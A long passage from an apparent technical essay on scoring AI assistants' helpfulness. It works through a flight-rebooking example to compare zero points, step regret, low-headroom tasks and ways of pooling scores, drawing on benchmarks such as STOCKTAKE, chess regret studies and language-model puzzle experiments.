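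Raising negative scores to 0 can make a dangerous assistant look good. Suppose an assistant makes the 9-hour booking for nine travellers and the 720-hour blunder for a tenth. The average delay is 80 hours, compared with 24 if it had done nothing. Its average score is −2.8, correctly below the 0 for doing nothing. Raising the negative score to 0 lifts the average to 0.68, well above doing nothing. Range scores with the 720-hour action as the zero rank the two correctly but understate the damage, with 0.89 for the assistant and 0.97 for doing nothing. It seems better to keep the negative scores and also report how many tasks had negative scores.

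### The person alone

In everyday speech, helping someone means leaving them better off than they would have been alone. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues proposed a direct measure of this for robots that work with people. They define a robot's helpfulness as the reduction in cost from adding it, and its normalized helpfulness as that reduction divided by the largest reduction possible.

Their kitchen simulations covered six dishes, each in a tidy and a cluttered kitchen. The robot saved between 2 and 8 steps, a third to a half of what the person needed alone. The normalized helpfulness was 1 in all twelve cases, whether the robot saved 2 steps on sugar cookies in the tidy kitchen or 8 on a blueberry pie in the cluttered one. A search program had chosen the best joint plan each time, so the result illustrates the definition but isn't evidence of how good robots are.

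Helpfulness is negative when, for example, a clumsy robot keeps dropping the flour. If the person could never finish the task alone, Freedman and colleagues treat the cost of working alone as infinite, so any robot that makes the task possible is infinitely helpful. The normalized measure is then infinity divided by infinity. To score help for people who would otherwise fail, an evaluator has to put a finite cost on failure, such as the value of the missed trip.

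Freedman and colleagues also warn against counting only the person's effort. If the person and the robot could each do the whole job, normalized helpfulness would then be highest when the robot did everything. A robot designed to maximize it would behave like a lackey, and the person would have a reason to be lazy. One possible solution is to penalize waiting, because it takes time, so that the best plan shares the work. Freedman and colleagues are not sure, though, that doing nothing should always be penalized. A similar problem arises with the flight assistant, where an evaluator who counted only the minutes the traveller spent rebooking would favour an assistant that never asked a question.

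A newer robotics benchmark, *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026), reports the number of steps saved without normalizing it. It separately reports how often the whole task succeeds, which the number of steps saved does not measure.

The main difficulty with this zero point is that it varies from person to person. A frequent flyer who, without help, would have found a seat arriving 7 hours late is worse off with the booking that arrives 9 hours late, which scores (7 − 9)/(7 − 4) = −0.67. The score therefore depends on the group of users as well as the assistant, and the evaluator has to measure what those users achieve without the assistant. If nobody knows what the person would have done, Freedman and colleagues assume the person would have acted as well as possible alone, which gives a lower bound on the robot's helpfulness.

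### A random choice

Using a random choice as the zero point requires no data about people and no decision about a default. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of sequential decision tasks, gives random play a score of 0 and the strongest available program for each task a score of 1. It adapts the long-standing practice of scoring Atari programs on a scale from random play to a human player's performance.

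The quality of a random choice varies greatly between tasks. *How Far From a Worst Solution a Random Solution of a kCSP* (Culus and Toulouse, 2018) studies where it falls between the worst and best solutions of puzzles where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, and each condition says whether the sum of three variables must be odd or even. Switching every variable makes odd sums even and even sums odd, so the new assignment satisfies exactly the conditions that the old one failed. If the best assignment satisfies 90 of 100 conditions, the worst satisfies 10, and a random one satisfies 50 on average. In puzzles of this kind, a random choice always has an average range score of 0.5.

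With two variables per condition, the range score of a random choice can be close to 0. Suppose there are 100 variables and every pair should be equal, which makes 4,950 conditions. The best assignment satisfies them all. The worst, with fifty 0s and fifty 1s, satisfies 2,450, and a random one satisfies 2,475 on average. The range score of a random choice is 25/2,500 = 0.01. So a range score of 0.5 is no better than guessing in the three-variable puzzles but far better than guessing here. Using the random choice as the zero point gives guessing an average score of 0 in both.

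Using a random choice as the zero point does not remove the crowding, though. If the evaluator adds the 720-hour action to the five in the flight example, the average delay of a random choice rises from 24.6 to 140.5 hours, and the booking's score rises from 0.76 to 0.96. Even listing the same bad flight twice would raise the score. This zero point makes most sense when the task has a fixed set of moves, as a game does.

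A score well below 0 means that something is steering the assistant towards bad actions, since ignorance alone should lead to results near chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found below-chance results with language models playing small card and dice games. One of its measures, sequential rationality, is roughly how well a player chooses at each point given what it knows. On this measure, a uniformly random player scored 0.557 in Liar's Dice, a Mistral model 0.158 and a Qwen model 0.107. If a rebooking assistant did similarly badly, an evaluator might check whether it was reading the list of arrival times backwards.

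### A simple rule

A simple rule usually sets a higher standard than the worst action or doing nothing. For the zero point, Deb and Krishnan use a fixed top-up rule for ordering stock, and Ta and colleagues use the best answer possible without asking any questions. An assistant that scores below 0 does worse than the simple rule, so its owner could replace it with a few lines of code.

But a rule may suit some tasks much better than others. Baek and colleagues compare language models with a standard ordering formula, which estimates demand from past sales and assumes that deliveries arrive on schedule. The table shows the results for the formula and for Gemini 3 Flash without it. In the last column, zero is the result of following the formula instead of the result of ordering nothing.

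| Test condition | Formula | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, with the formula as zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady demand | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.75 |
| Unpredictable deliveries, some of them lost | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The model seems to do better with steady demand when the zero point is ordering nothing, but it seems to do better with unpredictable deliveries when the zero point is the formula, largely because the formula does so badly there. Readers therefore need the rule's own results as well as the assistant's score. The last column is approximate because it converts averages, whereas a proper calculation would rescore each case.

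### The better of the person or the AI alone

A person who makes decisions with advice from an AI system could ignore the advice or always follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the better of these two policies as the zero. A score of 1 goes to an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of each case, the person's own judgment and the AI's recommendation, and picks whichever of the two has the higher expected payoff.

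They apply this scale to three earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with several kinds of help from an AI system that was consistently better at the task. The teams scored below 0 in almost every condition, so people would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the people's own judgements, which makes the experiment a poor test of whether people and AI can achieve more together.

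In another experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The teams scored above 0 but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that overreliance caused little of the loss, and that most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better on a common scale when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

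This zero can mislead if the evaluator compares only averages. Suppose half the users would score 0.3 alone, the other half would score 0.7, and the AI alone scores 0.5. The users and the AI both average 0.5, so the zero is 0.5. If the weaker users copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 0.6. They appear to gain from working together, although each team only matches the better of its user's solo score and the AI's.

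Baek and colleagues raise this problem and test for it in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. People who saw only the formula's advice averaged 0.466 on the ordering task. A language model working alone with the formula's advice averaged 0.482, and people who saw advice from both averaged 0.534. By comparing the spread of results across groups, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better than either they or the AI would have done separately.

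This score measures how much more the assistant and the traveller achieve together than the better of the two achieves alone. An assistant that books the best flight without the traveller's help scores zero, because that result is already the zero point.

### Which zero to use

The evaluator should set the zero at what would happen if the assistant were not used. For a traveller deciding whether to use it, that is how well the traveller would do alone. For an airline deciding whether to let it act on cancellations, when most passengers would otherwise wait, the zero is doing nothing. For a company that could instead run a cheap program that follows a simple rule, it is the result of that rule. For an employer deciding whether staff should share a job with an AI system, it is the result of whichever would do better alone. A random choice is useful mainly for checking that a test can detect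 any skill. The worst action suits short, closed lists of actions when the evaluator wants to know how serious the mistakes were.

How well the person does without the assistant seems the best zero point for a general helpfulness score. If there are no data on that, doing nothing is a reasonable substitute.

The evaluator should report two scores when readers face different decisions. The 9-hour booking scores 0.75 compared with doing nothing but only 0.17 compared with accepting the airline's first offer, and either number alone would mislead somebody. A range score always needs a companion, namely the range score of doing nothing. If the assistant's range score is s and that of doing nothing is r, then

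score with doing nothing as the zero = (s − r) / (1 − r)

For the booking, this is (63/68 − 48/68) / (1 − 48/68) = 15/20 = 0.75. The conversion works for one task at a time, so the evaluator has to do it before averaging across tasks. Scores that are close together also need enough decimal places. With the 720-hour action in the set, the rounded scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would give 0.02/0.03 = 0.67 instead of 0.75.

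## Scoring a sequence of actions

A rebooking usually takes several steps, and the value of each depends on the ones that follow. Holding a seat is worth nothing if nobody pays for it before the hold expires. To score a single step, an evaluator therefore has to assume something about the later ones, usually that the assistant acts as well as possible from then on.

Let V\*(s) be the average utility that the best policy would achieve from situation s onwards, where the situation includes what the assistant knows. Let Q\*(s, a) be the average utility of taking action a in that situation and following the best policy afterwards. V\*(s) is then the highest Q\*(s, a) of any available action, and the regret of a step is

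step regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

This is the amount by which the action lowered the best result the assistant could still expect.

Suppose the assistant is holding the seat that would get the traveller there 4 hours late. The airline warns that it will release the seat to a long waiting list at noon, and the assistant lets noon pass. It then books the best remaining option, which arrives 20 hours late. For the first step, letting noon pass, V\* is −4 and Q\* is −20, so the regret is 16 hours. For the second step, the booking, both are −20, so the regret is zero. The total regret of 16 hours equals the avoidable delay.

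### Why step regrets add up

The same holds for any number of steps. Suppose an episode has n steps and ends with a utility of u. By definition, Q\*(s, a) is the average of V\* in the situation that comes next, so on average

step regret at step t = V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁)

When the evaluator adds these up, each V\* in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the first and last remain, and the last is simply u, because nothing is left to decide:

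expected sum of step regrets = V\*(s₁) − E[u]

The right side is the total expected regret of the episode. If some utility comes before the episode ends, such as from a meal voucher, the evaluator includes it in the Q\* of the step that earned it, and the terms still cancel.

The identity above is the special case of the performance difference lemma in which one of the two policies being compared is the best one. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma for any two policies when later rewards count for less, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version for a fixed number of steps and traces the idea back to 1960.

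The identity holds for averages. In a single episode, the traveller may arrive late because the plane broke down, even though the flight was well chosen. That loss does not appear in any step regret, because Q\* includes the chance of a breakdown. An evaluator who can calculate V\* and Q\* can therefore judge the assistant's decisions from one episode without counting luck.

### Why step scores do not

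It is tempting to turn each step regret into a relative score and average the scores. With doing nothing (24 hours late) as the zero, the lost seat gives these results:

| | Best still achievable | After the action | Headroom | Regret | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letting the seat go | 4 hours late | 20 hours late | 20 hours | 16 hours | 0.2 |
| Booking the best remaining seat | 20 hours late | 20 hours late | 4 hours | 0 hours | 1.0 |
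| Whole episode | 4 hours late | 20 hours late | 20 hours | 16 hours | 0.2 |

The step scores average 0.6, three times the score of the whole episode. The second step earns full marks for choosing well among options that the first step had ruined. Scoring an assistant only against the options it has left itself does not penalize it for destroying the others. The assistant can also raise its average with routine work. If it correctly carries out eight more simple steps, such as entering the traveller's name, its ten step scores average 0.92.

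The regrets can be added because they are all in hours, but the scores can't because each is a fraction of a different headroom. Weighting each score by its headroom gives (0.2 × 20 + 1.0 × 4)/24 = 0.33 instead of the correct 0.2, because it counts the 4 hours that remained after the mistake twice, when they were already part of the original 20. Multiplying the scores gives 0.2 here, but only because doing nothing has the same result at both steps and no outcome depends on chance.

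The evaluator should instead add up the regrets and divide the total by the headroom at the start. That gives 16/20 = 0.8, so the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. To show where an assistant went wrong, the evaluator can divide each step's regret by the same 20 hours. The first step then accounts for 0.8 of the headroom and the second for none.

### Small losses and chess moves

Step scores can also stay high while the outcome slowly gets worse. Suppose an assistant takes twenty steps and each delays the earliest possible arrival by 15 minutes. Every step scores above 0.98, but the traveller arrives 9 hours late instead of 4, and the episode scores 0.75.

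*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina, 2020) describes this danger in a simulated traffic light. The controller can return to the previous light within three steps, so a wrong switch is never a disaster. In one situation, the values of the better and worse actions are −1431.2 and −1438.0, a difference of less than half a percent. But each value assumes that the controller acts perfectly afterwards. A controller that keeps choosing the worse action can do much worse than any single difference suggests.

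*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2023) measures step regret in chess, using 1.57 billion moves from almost 22 million games. A chess engine estimates how many points the player can expect after the best move and after the move actually played, where a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. The difference is the loss for that move, and these losses are added up over the game. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game over about 53 moves, which is less than 0.01 points per move. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3 points per game. A player can lose more than 1 point in a game because the opponent's mistakes can raise the player's expected score again.

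The best version of the chess engine Stockfish had a loss of −0.29 points per game in Ismail's data. A negative loss, which is equivalent to a relative score above 1, is impossible against true best play, so the engines that evaluated Stockfish's moves must have been weaker than Stockfish.

Computers have worked out the exact result of best play for chess endings with at most six pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these results to find blunders, which they define as moves that worsen the outcome under best play. They had 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move there can be a blunder. The regret for a lost position belongs to the earlier move that lost the game.

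### Models that look when they should not

Zhang's time-travel puzzles apply step regret to language models. An agent reads some records and then goes back to change the past. In each of the 60 worlds, a program calculates V\* and Q\* by taking the highest value wherever the agent has a choice and the average wherever a record could show different things. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so these values are chances of success. Reading a record has its own Q\*, like any other action.

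The models played each world under each of two rules, with prompts that differed only in the paragraph stating the rule. Under the first rule, reading a record only provides information. Under the second, which Zhang calls the lock, whatever the agent has read stays true, so a change that contradicts it fails. In 30 of the worlds, one record is a trap that the agent should not read under the lock. In 15 others, the agent has to read a certain record, which locks nothing it needs. In the last 15, a record locks a fact but is worth reading anyway.

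No simple habit works in all three groups. Under the lock, an agent that reads everything succeeds 40%, 51% and 76% of the time, and an agent that reads nothing succeeds 66%, 50% and 51% of the time. The best policy succeeds 90%, 96% and 90% of the time.

Each of the five models played every world 12 times under each rule. These are the results for the 30 worlds with a trap:

| Model | Success without the lock | Success with the lock | Read the trap, with the lock | Regret per episode, with the lock |
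| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Flash | 94% | 89% | 4% | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 82% | 28% | 0.107 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 76% | 39% | 0.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 67% | 56% | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 45% | 72% | 0.449 |

With the lock, the best policy would have succeeded in 91% of the same episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell 24 points short of that, and its step regrets add up to 0.242. For all five models, the shortfall in success and the total regret agree to within about 2 points, as the identity implies. The remaining differences are due to luck and rounding.

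The success rates show how much the lock hurt each model, but not which step caused the loss. By step regret, nearly all the loss for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet came from the decision to read. These three had almost no regret without the lock, so they could solve the puzzles. After reading a trap, they usually did about as well as they still could, so their later steps would have looked nearly perfect if Zhang had scored each step only against the options that remained.

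Step regret also detects bad decisions that happen to turn out well. In the world with the dragon's head, the head has already gone on the van three times in ten. The photograph then shows an empty stand, and an agent that looked can still succeed. The success rate counts those episodes as full successes, but the regret for looking is 0.7 whatever the photograph shows.

When a trap had locked a change that Sonnet needed, Sonnet still attempted the change in 39% of cases. These attempts had no regret because by then no plan could succeed, though they looked as if Sonnet had misunderstood the rule. Almost all of Sonnet's replies in these cases predicted that the change would fail, and most added that trying had no downside.

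Zhang also tested a reworded version of the lock rule. Haiku read traps about as often as before (30% of the time, compared with 28%), but its success rate fell from 82% to 76%. Step regret shows that a little under half of the extra loss came from the final step, the journey back. In 17 cases, Haiku applied the rule to records it had not read and gave up a change that would have worked.

The models seem able to work out what a record locks but often fail to do so before reading it. In a world about a set of scrolls, travelling back at once gives a 60% chance of success, but looking at a photograph first lowers it to 30%. Haiku wrote down the information it needed to work this out, but looked at the photograph without comparing the two options. When Zhang added a sentence to the rule saying that reading can make some changes impossible, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read between a third and a half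 fewer traps. When the same reminder appeared under every record, they read traps 1–6% of the time, about as rarely as when notes named the exact fact each record locked. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

The percentages depend on the wording, since Sonnet read the trap in 77% of episodes under the reworded rule. The worlds are artificial, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write and check them, which might affect the two Claude models' results. However, the lock caused regret for every model under both wordings.

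### What to assume about the later steps

An evaluator scoring a step can assume that the best available actions will follow it, or can predict which actions actually will. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) introduces with a wedding invitation from a former partner. It would be best to accept and be pleasant, and second best to decline. But if you accept, you will in fact get drunk and ruin the day, which is the worst outcome. Possibilists say you should accept because you could be pleasant at the wedding, while actualists say you should decline because you wouldn't be.

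In the flight example, suppose the assistant can book a direct flight that arrives 9 hours late or a connection that arrives 4 hours late. Someone has to confirm the connection by noon, or the traveller arrives 24 hours late. The assistant books the connection, but someone confirms it only half the time, so the traveller arrives 14 hours late on average.

| Who has to confirm | What the evaluator assumes | Regret for choosing the connection | Average regret for not confirming |
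| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant | It will confirm | 0 hours | 10 hours |
| The assistant | It will forget half the time, as it does | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| The traveller | The traveller will confirm | 0 hours | 10 hours, the traveller's |
| The traveller | The traveller will forget half the time, as real ones do | 5 hours | none, since it is not the assistant's step |

If the assistant has to confirm, an evaluator who assumes best play counts only the forgotten confirmation as a mistake. The regrets add up to 10 hours, the difference between arriving 14 and 4 hours late. If the evaluator instead assumes the assistant's own later behaviour, choosing the connection is also a mistake, because the direct flight is better when the assistant will forget to confirm. But the regrets then add up to 15 hours, more than the traveller lost, because the evaluator has counted the same forgetfulness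 twice. Best play is therefore the better assumption for a score.

Until someone fixes the fault, the assistant's own behaviour is still useful for deciding what it should do, so a forgetful assistant should book the direct flight. The philosopher Travis Timmerman describes a "practical ought" of this kind, which takes a person's shortcomings into account and may recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later.

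Research on why AI agents fail often relies on the agents' own later behaviour. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same test and lets events unfold from the corrected step. Suppose arriving more than 12 hours late is a failure and the assistant always forgets to confirm. The earliest change that prevents the failure is booking the direct flight, so under this test the decisive error is the choice of flight rather than the forgetting. The test also treats every decisive error as equally bad, whereas step regret measures how bad each one is.

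*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes change. This can reveal a mistake the agent rarely makes, but not one it makes every time, unless the evaluator substitutes a different action.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an evaluator who blames an earlier event should restart the agent from that point, because reading the transcript can't separate a cause from a coincidence. They also show that a restart can easily go wrong if the saved state is incomplete. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from exact copies, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the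 time, because the saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only the grades would have missed the problem.

When the user takes the next step, a score that assumes best play can make a bad helper look good. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied a form of chess in which a strong and a weak player share a side, and a coin toss decides who makes each move. The weak player was Maia, a program that imitates human amateurs. One strong player, which looked ahead using a model of Maia, gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move. The top engine Leela, on the other side, gave up 1.16, so it was the better player by step regret under best play. But the Maia paired with Leela gave up 4.21 percentage points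 per move, and the other Maia only 3.37. The side without Leela took 66.5% of the game points, even though its strong player took only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Part of that success came from setting traps for the opposing Maia rather than from helping its partner.

People's results also differ from those of best play in positions that an engine rates as equal. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 such positions in games on the website Lichess. One side typically did about 2 percentage points better than expected from the players' ratings, and in most positions the same side did better when Park repeated the measurement with different accounts. The positions may not be the only cause, since players choose openings that suit them.

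To score helpfulness, the evaluator should assume that the assistant will take the best available actions in its later steps and that the user will behave realistically. The regrets for each step still add up to the total regret, because the user's reactions are treated as part of the situation the assistant faces. With a traveller who forgets half the time, the best available option is the direct flight, which gets them there 9 hours late, and the assistant's regret for booking the connection is 5 hours.

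But the evaluator needs a good model of the user. Hamade and colleagues replaced the standard Maia with versions that imitated 23 individual players, while their helper still relied on a general model of players at a similar level. The helper's median share of the points fell to 53.3%.

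## Scoring tasks on which little can be done

A second traveller would arrive 23 hours late with the best available booking and 24 hours late if the assistant did nothing, so the headroom is one hour. If the assistant does nothing, it loses one hour relative to the best booking and scores (24 − 24)/(24 − 23) = 0, whereas with the first traveller it lost five hours and scored 0.75. If it makes a booking that gets the second traveller there 25 hours late, it scores −1.

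Each hour changes the score by one divided by the headroom, which is 0.05 points for the first traveller and a whole point for the second. Dividing by the headroom also magnifies errors in the upper reference, so a one-hour mistake can make the second traveller's score meaningless.

Small headroom also makes scores coarse. If the evaluator records lateness in whole hours, an assistant that does the second traveller no harm can score only 0 or 1. Ausiello and Paschos describe a version of the differential ratio (the range score) that avoids such cases by judging a method only on problems whose solutions can have many different values. The number of different values is at most one more than the headroom divided by the smallest possible step.

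### Why the headroom is small

The person may already be fine, the situation may be beyond help, or the assistant may lack the means to help. In each of these examples, the headroom is one hour.

| Cause | Example | Doing nothing | Best the assistant can do | Best anyone could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already fine | The airline has already found the traveller a good seat | 2 hours late | 1 hour late | 1 hour late |
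| Beyond help | A storm has closed the airport until tomorrow | 24 hours late | 23 hours late | 23 hours late |
| Lacks the means | Another airline has a seat, but the assistant cannot book it | 24 hours late | 23 hours late | 8 hours late |

The evaluator can tell these cases apart with two checks. The first is how the traveller fares if the assistant does nothing, which shows whether the traveller needs help. If so, the evaluator can recalculate the best result with more available actions or more information. A large improvement means the operator could make the assistant more useful by giving it better tools or data. If the result barely changes, there is probably little that any assistant could do for the traveller.

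The choice of action may matter little even in a bad situation. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that irrigates crops. Pests reduce the harvest but don't affect how much water the program should supply. The closed airport is similar, because the traveller loses most of a day whatever the assistant does.

The headroom also depends on the zero point. If the first traveller would have found the 4-hour flight without help, the headroom is zero when the lower reference is what the traveller would achieve alone, but still 20 hours when the lower reference is doing nothing.

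### Remedies for a single task

Evaluators have several ways to stop tasks with little headroom from distorting an average. The table applies some of them to the two travellers, assuming the assistant makes the 9-hour booking for the first and does nothing for the second.

| Method | Average for the two travellers |
| --- | --- |
| Take the mean of the two scores | (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375 |
| Divide the gain by at least 5 hours | (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375 |
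| Divide the regret by at least 5 hours, and subtract from 1 | (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775 |
| Drop tasks with less than 5 hours of headroom | 0.75 |
| Weight the scores by headroom | 15/21 = 0.71 |

None of these results is a miscalculation. They differ because each method gives the second traveller's lost hour a different importance.

When the best and worst solutions have the same value, Ausiello and Paschos define the ratio as 1. This is reasonable for a range score, since every available action is then as good as the best. It can be badly wrong for a baseline score, where doing nothing scores zero. If doing nothing and making the best booking both get the traveller there 24 hours late, the headroom is zero, and the rule would give the assistant full marks even if it made the traveller 72 hours late. An evaluator who uses a baseline score should therefore give a 1 only to results that match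 the upper reference.

Even then, the score for an assistant that does nothing jumps from 1 to 0 when the headroom goes from zero to one minute. Under this definition, the average score also doesn't show how many tasks had any headroom. If half the tasks on a test have none, an assistant that never acts would average at least 0.5.

A minimum denominator removes the jump, but the evaluator has to decide what to divide by it. Suppose the minimum is 5 hours. If the evaluator divides the gain over doing nothing, the best possible booking for the second traveller scores only 1/5 = 0.2, so a perfect assistant looks poor. If the evaluator divides the regret and subtracts the result from 1, the best booking scores 1, doing nothing scores 0.8 and arriving an hour later still scores 0.6. The second method seems better, because a small loss lowers the score only slightly. But it gives an idle assistant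 a high mark, and the score no longer measures what fraction of the possible improvement the assistant delivered.

Evaluators can also drop such tasks. Deb and Krishnan did this twice in *STOCKTAKE*, their test of models that order stock. Before testing any model, they chose fifty sequences of events, or seeds, from a pool of 200. They discarded seeds on which the top-up rule and the reference program cost nearly the same, because these could not separate good decisions from bad. The top-up rule still turned out cheaper than the reference program on one of the fifty, so they excluded that seed from the average scores. They flagged three more with headroom under $700 but kept them.

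The excluded seed had negative headroom, which flips the sign of the score, so a model that beat the top-up rule there would have scored below 0. Deb and Krishnan also count the seeds on which each model cost less than the rule. This count needs no division, so it can include all fifty seeds. Comparing the count with the number of negative scores shows that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the rule on the excluded seed, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 did not.

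The three flagged seeds are a problem because the reference program's cost is noisy. The program makes some random choices, so Deb and Krishnan average its cost over 20 runs, with a standard error of up to 1.8%. On a cost of $7,000, that is about $126, or 18% of a $700 headroom. On seed 1, where the headroom was $2,169, the same error would be about 6% of the headroom.

Discarding tasks in advance, based only on the references, is fair to the models because nobody can then remove the tasks on which a favoured model did badly. However, it hides how assistants behave when they should do very little. The two weaker models in *STOCKTAKE* seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection, and a test without quiet periods can't show whether they would also do this when nothing was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5's results offer some reassurance. On the nine seeds where it scored below 0, about nine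 in ten of its air shipments coincided with a real disruption, so it was overreacting to genuine problems.

The simplest remedy is to report the raw difference beside the score. Reporting "0.75, with 5 hours lost" and "0, with 1 hour lost" makes it clear that the lower score was the smaller failure. However, raw differences don't show how much was possible, and an evaluator can't add hours lost on one task to dollars lost on another without deciding what an hour is worth.

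### Means, medians and pooled scores

A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few extreme scores. The choice between them reverses the order of the two weaker models in *STOCKTAKE*:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Seeds on which it beat the top-up rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
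| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks below Grok 4.5 on the mean but above it on the median, and it beat the top-up rule on seven more seeds. It usually did slightly better than the rule, but some of its scores were very low.

A very low score can come from a large loss or from little headroom. Overspending by $1,000 on a seed with $700 of headroom lowers that seed's score by 1.43 and the average over 49 seeds by 0.03. Errors of that size on the three flagged seeds could account for most of the 0.10 difference between the two models' means. Deb and Krishnan's averages don't show whether this happened, so it would be unwise to conclude much from which model has the higher mean alone.

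The median has the opposite fault, because it can hide disasters. If the assistant makes the 9-hour booking for nine travellers and the 720-hour blunder for a tenth, its median score is 0.75, the same as if all ten had arrived 9 hours late.

Pooling avoids both problems when the tasks share a unit. The evaluator adds up the gains over the lower reference and divides by the total headroom. For the two travellers, the gains are 15 hours and 0 hours, and the headrooms are 20 hours and 1 hour, so the pooled score is 15/21 = 0.71, meaning the assistant saved 71% of the hours it could have saved.

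This is the same as weighting each score by its headroom. Let sᵢ be the score on task i and Hᵢ the headroom. The gain on the task is Hᵢsᵢ, so

pooled score = Σ Hᵢsᵢ / Σ Hᵢ

The first traveller has a weight of 20/21 and the second a weight of 1/21.

Pooling also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose each traveller's arrival varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.05 for the first traveller and 1 for the second. The mean of the two scores has a standard deviation of ½√(0.05² + 1²), or about 0.50, which is larger than the mean. The pooled score has a standard deviation of √2/21, or about 0.07.

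Tasks with no headroom can stay in the pool. If a third traveller would arrive 24 hours late at best, and the assistant's booking gets them there 30 hours late, the total gain falls to 15 + 0 − 6 = 9 hours while the total headroom stays at 21. The pooled score drops to 0.43, so the harm counts even though the third traveller has no score of their own.

What pooling hides is any pattern of failure on small tasks. An assistant could ignore every traveller with an hour to gain and lose almost nothing. One compromise is to weight each score by the headroom raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

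weight of task i = Hᵢ^α / Σ Hⱼ^α

With α = 0 every task counts equally, and with α = 1 the weights match those of the pooled score. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) uses this formula to weight the components of a complicated action rather than tasks. With α = 0.5, the two travellers average 0.61. This average is harder to interpret than a pooled score because it is not a share of the hours the assistant could have saved.

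The weights are also right only if an hour matters equally to everyone. If the second traveller would miss a funeral by arriving 24 hours late but not by arriving 23 hours late, that one hour may matter more than the first traveller's twenty. The evaluator should correct this in the utility rather than the weights, because changing only the weights would leave the headroom looking small when it is large.

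When all tasks in a test share a unit, the pooled score seems the best main figure, reported alongside the number of tasks on which the assistant did harm. When the units differ, both the median and the mean are worth reporting, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual tasks.

### Headroom as a measure of stakes

Weighting by headroom treats it as a measure of how much is at stake. Researchers who study how to explain the behaviour of AI agents use a similar quantity for single decisions. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to give people a short summary of how an agent behaves, so they needed to pick out the moments that matter. They define the importance of a state as

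I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

where Q(s, a) is the value the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. In a city, choosing a turn is unimportant if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so that decision is important.

Amir and Amir tested this on agents that play Mrs. Pacman, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. Their program ran 50 games and kept the five clips around the most important states. People who watched these clips were significantly more likely to pick the better of two agents than people who watched random clips or the first clips from a game. Researchers still use the measure, for instance as part of a baseline method in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

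Later work changes what the best action is compared with. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract the average value of all the actions from the best action's value, and call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, whether a self-driving car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side hardly matters on an empty motorway, but matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard. They argue that on many tasks most states are like the empty motorway. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts a variant that subtracts the value of the second-best action. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead measures how widely the expected results of the actions are spread.

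The table compares these measures for the first traveller, using the five actions from before, with delays of 4, 9, 14, 24 and 72 hours. The last column adds the action that sends the passport away. The table gives the spread as a standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Measure of stakes | Five actions | With the 720-hour action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best minus worst | 68 hours | 716 hours |
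| Best minus average | 20.6 hours | 136.5 hours |
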